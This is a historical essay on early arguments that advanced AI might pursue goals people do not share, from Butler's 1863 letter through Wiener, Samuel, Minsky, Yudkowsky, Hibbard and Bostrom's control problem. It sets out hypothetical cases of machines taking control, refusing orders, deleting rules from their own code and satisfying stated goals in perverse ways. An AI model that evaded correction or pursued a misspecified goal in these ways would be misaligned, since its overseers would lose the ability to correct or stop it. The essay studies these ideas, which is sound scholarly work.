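# Early arguments that advanced AI might not share human values, 1863 to 2014

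## The writers, their period and the terms they used

Between 1863 and 2014, a small group of novelists, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers argued that machines might become more intelligent than people and then act on goals that people do not share. Researchers now try to prevent this by making an AI system's goals match what people want, a task they call alignment. Most of the early writers never used the word. They wrote decades apart, and the machines they imagined ranged from steam engines to mathematical abstractions.

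### From Butler to Bostrom

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed Cellarius, a pen name of the English writer Samuel Butler. The letter, one of the founding texts of the subject, is mainly about machines outgrowing people. Butler was thinking of watches and steam engines. He treated them as a new kingdom of life, improving far faster than animals do, and thought it only a question of time before they held "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He wrote hardly anything about what machines might want, and gave them no aims that could clash with ours. He thought they would have the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants" and would probably treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs.

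Alan Turing, who laid much of the theoretical foundation of computing, discussed the idea in two BBC radio talks. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, he reasoned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought the danger remote, but almost certain to come within a thousand years if it came at all. He wrote the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In it he supposed that thinking machines, which would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel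 *Erewhon*.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), quotes the remark about the power supply as a warning. Other readers have found comedy in the talks, or satire on intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Whatever the tone, Turing's point was that our pride would suffer even if the off switch worked. He did not argue that the switch would fail, or explain what the machines would want once they had control.

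Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used existing programs to warn about the purposes people put into machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a hypothetical machine that was closer to a brain. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", and held that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Good wrote the paper in 1965, and readers remember it mainly for the "intelligence explosion" he expected once machines could design better machines.

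Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at MIT, wrote about the prospect in the same years as Good. In 1966, as quoted in *The Mind of the Machine*, he called it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". In 1984 he wrote an afterword to *True Names*, a story by the novelist and computer science professor Vernor Vinge. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988. According to the book's summary in the online *Timeline of AI safety*, he thought machines with human-level intelligence were feasible within fifty years and regarded them as humanity's children. Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" brought Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a wider audience. Vinge was concerned about a mind that ran perhaps a million times faster than its keepers, and said little about how the machine would work.

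The extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits, started a mailing list in 1991. According to Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of the early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), hundreds of discussions on the list contributed to the later writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so an outsider cannot easily establish who proposed what.

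On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", by which the founders meant a program that would rewrite its own code. The institute later turned from hastening advanced AI to addressing its dangers, and in early 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments of the preceding decade. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, but some AI specialists, including Wilks, did not.

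By 2014 the machine under discussion was an idealised agent that scores every possible outcome and picks the action with the best expected score. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why an agent that nobody can build is worth studying. No computer can search the full tree of possible games, but Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how an ideal player would search it gave programmers the concepts to judge practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of description for general intelligence, and wanted it early, because mistakes could kill people.

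These writers hardly discuss trained language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Neural networks became the dominant method only from 2012 onward, after the main arguments had been made. Wilks complains that Bostrom puts inference and goals at the centre of AI, although machine learning had by then made that combination much less central. This seems a fair description of the book, but how much it weakens the arguments depends on whether trained systems come to behave like goal-seeking agents anyway.

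### Goals, utility and superintelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to a final one. If Anna wants to spend an evening with an old friend across town, the evening is her final goal and catching the bus is an instrumental one. If the friend cancels, she no longer has a reason to catch the bus. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes final goals as "purposes" and bases the paper's two theses on this distinction. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones.

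A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. Say Anna gives 10 to arriving on time and 4 to arriving late, and takes off 2 in either case if she has paid for a taxi. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

An expected-utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. Suppose a traveller's utility function gives 10 points for arriving on time and 4 for arriving late, and subtracts 2 for a taxi fare. A bus that is on time 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and a taxi that is on time 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7, so the maximiser takes the bus. If the function leaves out the fare, the taxi scores 9.7 and wins, even if the ride costs a month's wages. A maximiser considers only what its function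 includes, however much the person who wrote the function may care about other things.

People do not obviously decide in this way. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, note that anger and sadness drive many human choices, and infer that human-level intelligence does not require utility maximisation. They leave open whether superintelligence would require it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the method is incomplete even on paper. To compare actions, an agent must work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take, and no existing theory specifies exactly how to do this.

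Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many general domains, and admits that the definition is vague. Wilks explains that it specifies many general domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow fields such as arithmetic and chess. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to refer roughly to skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which does not include kindness or wisdom.

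### From "purpose" to "alignment"

In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener used the word "purpose". In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good used "motivation" instead, in quotation marks. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he advised people to watch the "motivation" of machines as they should watch that of politicians. The paper also proposed an association to deal with the dangers. As late as 2005, Bill Hibbard's *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* called for a political movement to regulate the "motives" of intelligent machines. Both words come from human psychology and suggest that machines have an inner life, though the argument does not depend on their having one.

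Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) introduced the term "Friendly", with a capital F, for an AI whose actions benefited people and did not harm them, however its designers achieved this. Bostrom's book called the task "the control problem", which included physically confining an AI and limiting its abilities as well as giving it good goals. Neither name lasted, and some researchers disliked "control" because it sounded adversarial.

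The replacement term, "aligned", appeared in two publications a few weeks apart in late 2014. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, published *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) on the website Edge on 14 November. In the passage that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reposted, Russell asked his colleagues to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and said they would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems. On 23 December MIRI released Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which it announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

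It is uncertain who coined the term "AI alignment". In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor from MIRI recalled that Russell had suggested it to the institute that year. The same contributor reported that drafts of the agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had "aligned AI" by 20 November. Those dates are consistent with MIRI having taken the term from Russell, although it had earlier used looser phrases about systems aligned with their programmers' intentions. Another contributor asked Russell in person, and he denied having named the problem.

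MIRI dropped the word "value" so that readers would not think that getting a machine to learn what to value was the whole job, when it was only one part. The shorter phrase spread slowly. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* dates its take-off to 2018, and Wikipedia's editors kept the older "motivation control" until April 2020.

### Who wrote the history

Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline, which begins with Butler and ends with Vinge's 1993 essay. He hoped to show that the ideas had grown gradually in many minds, and so to reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He listed each idea under the earliest source he had found and labelled it in the vocabulary of 2012. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), a story about machines that are ordered to guard people from harm and end up interfering in every part of life, appears under "perverse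 instantiation". This was Bostrom's phrase, from a book not yet published, for satisfying a stated goal in an unintended way. *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about an intelligent computer worm, appears under "convergent instrumental goals". The labels help readers find things, but they also make the older authors look like early members of a school that did not exist when they wrote, and make plot devices look like arguments.

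Muehlhauser's timeline lists new ideas about the dangers of AI, so it leaves out people who saw no danger. One commenter objected that most qualified people were sceptical and that Muehlhauser was making "a cherry picked set". Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion before 1993. The commenter answered that nobody bothers to refute an idea before it becomes popular, and another reader pointed out that the complaint was useful only if such criticism existed in print. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, was a qualified sceptic who did publish early. His 1960 reply to Wiener addressed Wiener's warning, though, not Good's intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser includes neither Samuel nor, more surprisingly, Wiener.

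Burden and co-authors divide the same material by method into three eras: speculation up to the turn of the millennium; decision theory, research institutes and online communities, ending with *Superintelligence*; and a third era shaped by deep learning. They call the early ideas "purely speculative", which understates Wiener's work, since he was describing programs that ran. They also leave him out of their account of the early period. *Timeline of AI safety* includes him. It bases its periods on institutions and publicity, and it describes the years before 1950 as having only fiction, although its own entries include Butler's letter and a 1948 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann on machines that build better machines.

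These histories draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, *Timeline of AI safety* repeats Muehlhauser's description of *The Adolescence of P-1* word for word. The early writers were not all independent either. Turing and Wiener both cite Butler, and Vinge built on Good. The legal scholar Richard Posner is more likely to have reached the worry alone, since his *Catastrophe* (2004) seemed to MIRI to owe nothing to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. However, Posner feared machines that would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species".

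## Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines, and Samuel's reply

Posner feared machines that would refuse orders, but Wiener thought machines could be dangerous even when they carried out orders to the letter, and most of his examples are of this kind. He first gave his 1960 paper as a lecture at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program had supplied Wiener's best evidence, replied in the same journal that September.

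### Learning, speed and purpose

Wiener entirely rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and used game-playing programs to explain why. Many people took this belief to mean that they could always interfere with a machine and change what it was doing. He thought the belief was responsible for much of the public's calm about machines.

The simplest such program gives each feature of a position a fixed weight, adds up the weighted features for every legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights would have been most closely associated with winning, and then plays on with those. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book he finished in August 1963, Wiener gives an example in which the weights for command of the board, mobility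 and number of pieces are 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. The programmer picks the features and the rule for revising the weights, but not the new weights themselves. A trick that once beat the program may fail after the weights change.

Wiener's evidence that a program can outgrow its author was Samuel's own record against his program after those 10 to 20 hours of play. The evidence is modest, because Samuel was no checkers expert, as Wiener acknowledged in the book, and with some instruction and practice he managed to beat the program again. The program was also clumsy at finishing off a won game, because it used the same strategy throughout. Wiener argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he would have had no trouble defeating it. This doesn't quite follow, since a programmer could know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still lose because it calculates further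 ahead. But he would not know its moves in advance, which is all the rest of Wiener's argument requires.

Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that this might happen long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. A driver whose car is heading for a wall has the same problem if the car reaches it before the driver can react. For this to happen, the machine only has to be faster than its operator, not more intelligent.

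An off switch does not solve the problem either, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who falls over because the limbs send back no information about their position. He thought automatic programming had a similar effect, because it hides from the designer many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He saw a similar problem wherever two partners work at very different speeds, including when people are the faster ones. Science, for example, develops so slowly compared with a human life that a scientist can hardly tell whether it is serving the ends he cares about.

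Wiener's last step is that when two agencies foreign to each other work together, and one has not fully explained the purpose to the other, the results will disappoint. He illustrated this with tales about magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy uses a spell to make a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because it doesn't stop. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory then arrives to say that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. When the father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door. In *God and Golem*, Wiener wrote that magic grants exactly what you ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you ...".

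Wiener concluded that if we cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once we have started it, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener worried most about the use of learning machines in nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that governments would use them to decide when to launch an attack. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, and the weapons would change too much in the meantime. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning them. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. This is a better argument than the fairy tales because it explains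 why even careful leaders who knew what they wanted would have to settle for a substitute purpose.

### Wrong purpose, late correction

Wiener's conclusion contains two claims that readers often confuse, that the machine has the wrong purpose and that nobody can intervene in time. The difference is easiest to see in the bottle factory example from his 1960 paper. The factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and an enormous stock of unsalable bottles may bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

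Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and can sell 6,000. An owner who counts the stock every week finds 28,000 surplus bottles after the first seven days, is annoyed, and changes the target. An owner who finds out after 180 days has 720,000 of them. The sum is simple:

surplus = (output − sales) × days until someone corrects the target

The factory owner goes bankrupt only if the target is bad and nobody corrects it in time. If he corrects a bad target quickly, he loses a week's overproduction. He can leave the factory alone for six months and stay solvent if the target is a good one, such as "make only as many as we can sell".

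The bottles are a mild example because they pile up steadily where anyone can see them. Wiener's war machine might do all its damage in one action, and then stopping it ten minutes late would be as bad as stopping it six months late. The two faults are also connected, because the harder it is to intervene, the more exactly people have to state what they want. A target of 6,000 bottles a day may be right in January and wrong in June, after a competitor has opened. An owner who checks the stock can adjust it, but if nobody is going to check, the target has to be right for circumstances that nobody has met yet. In *God and Golem*, Wiener observes that people normally look a certain distance ahead and adjust as difficulties come up, but the designer of a machine that runs by itself must foresee every step.

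The cases also differ in why nobody intervenes. The apprentice sees the water rising but has forgotten the word that stops the broom. The factory owner could stop production at any time but does not know that he should. The father with the monkey's paw lacks both the knowledge and the means to intervene, because he learns what his wish involved only after it has come true. A stop button would save the apprentice and a weekly stock report would save the owner, but neither would help the father.

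Wiener suggested some remedies. He would have hated to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he was about to hit a tree. He accepted "failsafe" design, which makes a device break down harmlessly, as when a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding. But this works only against dangers that the engineers have already recognised. For translation and medical diagnosis, he wanted systems that combined machines with human experts. A translation machine, for example, would offer several versions of a sentence and an expert would choose one. He expected a machine that completed diagnoses without a doctor to cause "much ill health and many deaths" sooner or later.

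All of these remedies put a person back into the process, which takes time. A translation bureau can tolerate the delay, but in a missile exchange the side that waits for a person to check may believe it is losing, and speed is a large part of the reason for using the machine. Wiener does not really resolve this problem. For missiles, he advised changing what people ask of the machine. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that nobody needs a system to tell us when to push the button. He wanted systems that would work out what happens if we push it under many different circumstances, and tell us when not to.

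### Intelligence and subservience

Wiener also argued in the 1960 paper that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, a point that fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. A master wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a duller Roman and ended up running the household. He thought that as machines become more capable, Butler's prophecy of their dominance comes nearer.

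Wiener's argument rests on one doubtful comparison, between a machine and an enslaved Greek. The Greek had purposes of his own before anyone enslaved him. He wanted comfort, influence and perhaps his freedom, and used his intelligence to get them. The broom has only the purpose the apprentice gave it. It is in a sense perfectly subservient, and the boy nearly drowns because it obeys him. The slave argument works for machines only if they have independent purposes, and Wiener does not explain where those would come from.

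A weaker reading of the passage holds up better. A master who cannot follow his slave's reasoning has to rely on the slave's advice, and so loses control of decisions even if the slave is loyal. This repeats the argument about speed and understanding. Still, a reader in 1960 could reasonably have thought that Wiener was predicting a rebellion.

### "A machine is not a genie"

Samuel seems to have read Wiener that way. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions are those its programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either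 believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's argument is a good reply to Wiener's example of the Greek slave. It also answers Wiener's example of the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. Wiener should have left that tale out, because the genie is malicious and Wiener gave no reason to expect malice from a computer.

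Wiener's argument about literal-minded machines does not depend on machines having a will, only on somebody stating a machine's purpose wrongly. Samuel's wording allows for this, because he traced a machine's apparent intentions to what the programmer "specified in advance", and a programmer can specify something other than what he intends. The subsidiary intentions that a machine derives from those specified make the problem worse. If the programmer of a war machine specifies victory on points, a plan to sacrifice the cities may follow by sound rules, even though the programmer put in everything that comes out. So Samuel's choice between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical leaves out the ordinary possibility that a machine follows bad instructions. The philosopher John Searle's later argument that machines want nothing has a similar gap.

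Wiener had also dealt with "nothing comes out" at the start of the May paper, before Samuel wrote it. In *God and Golem* he allowed that "in one sense" the programmer builds in all of a program's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the programmer must have foreseen the results. Good agreed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the computing-conference cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it, except when it goes wrong, had "begun to wear thin" now that programs played checkers and proved simple theorems. Some of the proofs were better than the programmers would have thought of. One showed that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle as congruent to its own mirror image, with no extra lines drawn. Pappus of Alexandria had found that proof many centuries earlier, but the programmers had not put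 it in.

Good also answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He pointed out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. Their lack of a will does not make them less dangerous.

Samuel and Wiener were closer on the question of blame than their exchange suggests, since both held people responsible for what machines do. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener about machines smarter than man, he replied that if man is not the smarter of the two, the result will be suicide and not assassination. In the same issue, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands. But the bottle manufacturer was not irresponsible in that way, because he made a reasonable request and learned too late what it involved.

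### The press in 1964

By 1964 the dispute had reached business magazines. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, sorted the public's fears into three: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to humiliate people, and that people would hand over important decisions to them. Only the third is close to Wiener's warning.

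Burck relied mainly on Samuel to argue against the fear of superior machines. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He now told *Fortune* that the checkers program consistently beat him, whereas in Wiener's accounts he won again after some study. He did not think this made the computer superior, because it won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a man years. This is a fair enough defence of human dignity, but it also nearly repeats Wiener's premise about speed, even though Samuel was supposed to be refuting him.

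Samuel also argued that people would necessarily remain in control. He reasoned that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed, and that showing it how takes a higher order of understanding than the machine's own. His checkers program fits this argument poorly, since he understood how it revised its weights but could not say beforehand what they would be. He allowed one possible exception, an artificial brain that might act independently of people, but he put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. The neural networks that became dominant after 2012 are not copies of the brain, but they weaken his argument because their programmers understand the training procedure far better than they understand what the trained network has learned.

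Burck also reported critics who shared Wiener's concerns. The psychologist Ulric Neisser said that we expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, while a computer can deal only with situations its programmer anticipated. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in *Science*, made both of Wiener's claims. They gave the example of a computer that plots a highway from physical factors alone and so ignores the ugliness it may create. They also feared that military systems would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. They advised keeping people in the process until we can better determine what we want from the machines.

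Burck called their case one-sided and complained that it came from supposition instead of experience, though he thought only fools would ignore it. He reassured readers that experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a business which left its judgment to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors. This is a sensible answer about bottle factories, where other owners can learn from one owner's bankruptcy, but nobody can rely on competition to correct a machine that has started a nuclear war.

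### Samuel's comments in 1981

Wiener died in March 1964, a month after the *U.S. News* interview. Seventeen years later the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on a paper Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed in his draft of 3 March, titled *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, but accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". The next day Samuel (1981) wrote to Masani that he had revised the comments because he found it hard to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. What appears to be the revised text still accuses Wiener of obsession but omits the claim that his fears were largely unjustified.

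The drafts also quote a sentence from 1952 in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine are not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener had therefore disclaimed the idea of a machine with a will eight years before Samuel objected to it. In one version of the drafts, Samuel called Wiener's conclusion "still valid".

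In support of his view that the fears were unjustified, Samuel could point out that by 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and caused no catastrophe. But Wiener's warning was chiefly about machines that learn, and few of these were yet used for anything important. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, a talk given two years after the drafts, Samuel (1983) admitted that his predictions for AI had not come true and called the state of machine learning "particularly distressing".

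## Why human values are hard to state

Wiener told people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. A bottle manufacturer could probably do this by thinking about his target a little longer. Later writers argued that this would not be enough for a machine with much wider powers, because what people want is too complicated to fit into a short instruction, and anything left out could lead the machine to do terrible things.

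The argument combines two claims, which Yudkowsky called the complexity of value and the fragility of value. The first is that it takes a lot of information to specify what people want. The second is that a specification that omits one part can lead to a worthless result, even if the rest is right. Neither claim implies the other. A four-digit PIN is short, but it fails if one digit is wrong. A digital photograph takes millions of numbers to describe, but nobody notices if a few hundred are wrong. The early writers needed both claims, because careful people could write down values that were fragile but simple, and a rough version would be enough if values were complex but not fragile.

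### Robots with good orders

Novelists found the problem first. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws. In order of priority, a robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction, must obey people, and must protect itself. Many of his stories are about how the laws go wrong. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they would like to hear, and its lies do more damage than the truth would have done.

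In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", the robots that guard people from harm take away cars, tools and sports, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Whoever wrote the robots' orders thought of safety, but not of freedom or having something worthwhile to do.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, turned the novelists' complaint into an argument. Rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule against harming people gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody. If the rules are separate from a very capable machine's goals, they are obstacles to those goals, and the machine could delete them from its own code or build a second machine without them. If the rules are part of its goals, somebody has to define "harm" and "human" exactly. Defining harm as pain in the nervous system,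 for example, would forbid surgery without anaesthetic but allow painless killing.

### Minsky's three risks

In his 1984 afterword to Vinge's *True Names*, Minsky treated the problem as one about the future of programming. He expected programmers to stop writing out procedures step by step. People would instead express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He thought this would bring some serious risks.

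One risk is self-deception. People like to say that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. Minsky thought this picture of the mind was out of date, because "we simply aren't made that way". Another risk comes from letting a servant, human or programmed, choose how to achieve a goal. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more accidents are possible, and Minsky cited two of the tales that Wiener had used. He thought the greatest risk would come when people designed goal-achieving programs that made themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to do this partly to avoid deciding what they wanted. If a genie offered them three wishes, they would begin with "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could put the machines' goals ahead of ours.

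Minsky (1984), in a "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue, listed the choice of means first and self-deception second. Self-deception is the more original point, because the father in "The Monkey's Paw" knew he wanted his son alive and only left that out of his wish, whereas Minsky's programmer may have no settled wish to state. Minsky was also imagining programs that understand people's intentions and still thought them dangerous, which matters for later disputes.

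Muehlhauser and Helm collected experiments that support Minsky on self-deception. In one, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each man a photograph and asked why he had chosen it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Few of the men noticed. The rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some said they liked her smile, though the woman they had actually picked looked solemn. Other studies they cite suggest that the smell of fresh bread or a feeling of cleanliness can change people's moral judgements, though psychologists have had trouble repeating some experiments of this kind.

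The experiments show that people are bad at identifying their own motives, but not how much information human values contain, since a person could be wrong about even a very simple preference. To argue that values are complex, Muehlhauser and Helm rely on brain research, which suggests that people value things through at least two systems, one based on habit and one on planning, and that both measure value against a changing reference point. But Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that the planning system may contain something more consistent than people's behaviour, and that values might become simpler after reflection. If so, the description of human values that a machine needs could be shorter than a full description of a brain.

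### A mother in a burning building

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of the complexity of human values, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), describes a device with no mind. The Outcome Pump resets time until an outcome you specify occurs. In the example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You could add that she must be alive, but she may then come out horribly burned, so you add her health, and so on. The pump also has a regret button and avoids any future in which you press it, but a burning beam can kill you before you reach the button.

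Yudkowsky accepts that the list of additions must end somewhere, because a brain is finite. He measures complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Some program of finite length would reproduce all the judgements you would make about your mother's rescue. Nobody has measured how long it would be, but he sees no reason to expect a short one. He argues that people value many things, and that these do not all reduce to happiness.

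He argued that human values are fragile by imagining futures that each lacked one of them. Without boredom, the future might consist of a single excellent experience repeated for ever. Without concern for contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without regard for consciousness, the future might be full of activity that nobody experiences.

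These examples are good evidence that each missing value matters, but weaker evidence for the stronger claim, which Yudkowsky sometimes makes, that almost any small error would destroy most of the future's value. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that they are all rather particular ways of being slightly wrong. Removing boredom completely is a drastic change, even if it takes only one deletion. A machine that disliked repetition 5% less than we do might produce a future we would find a little monotonous. People differ from one another by at least that much, and most of us don't think a future designed by a neighbour would be worthless.

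Muehlhauser and Helm tested whole moral theories in a similar way. They imagined an unstoppable "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. In fifty years it will return and enforce whatever moral principles you give it, literally and for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each running the same moment in a loop. If you tell it to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may find that each person's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, and that the easiest solution is to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

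The genie story is a severe but fair test of moral theories, since a theory that implies we should do such things has left something out. It is less convincing as a forecast about machines. The genie is dangerous because it has great power and recognises only precise specifications, and Muehlhauser and Helm build both properties into the story. Their critics disputed whether a real machine would take its instructions so literally.

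### Smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed that rules like Asimov's were hopelessly ambiguous, and proposed that machines learn what people value. In a 2001 journal article he suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, with human happiness serving as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. He described the emotion he wanted as "unconditional love for all humans".

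Yudkowsky quoted this proposal in a 2006 draft chapter on AI risk and asked whether a superintelligence with such values would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also told a story about an army project to train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the army's photographs, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. The story may be a legend. In Yudkowsky's version the tanks were photographed on cloudy days, but Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a version in which the days were sunny.

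Hibbard (2006) made three complaints in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message sent to several mailing lists on 5 June. He said he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He also said he had replaced the idea in 2004 with a design in which the machine never stops learning. In that design, one set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises reward it by agreeing with it. A second set learns how to behave, and its reward is the happiness the first set detects.

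Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same wrong lesson from the army's photographs. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code," so there is nothing separate from the code to look it over and reject it if it is foolish, as he thought Hibbard was picturing. The mistake would also stay hidden during training, because a young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces and nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, it makes so many that people's frowns hardly affect its total reward.

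On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Hibbard thought a machine that mistook a drawing for a person was plainly unintelligent. He now rejected hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure it would inevitably end badly. He kept long-term human happiness as the goal and listed six conditions for a fair test of his ideas. For example, the machine should treat a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people. It should combine people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason merely to change the size of the population. It should also give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and learn what produces lasting happiness in each person.

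Hibbard's list is good evidence for the complexity of value, though Yudkowsky unkindly compared it to "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". Hibbard had started with one sentence about happiness. Five years later he needed several extra conditions to rule out murder or overpopulation, and nothing in the list shows that its six items are enough.

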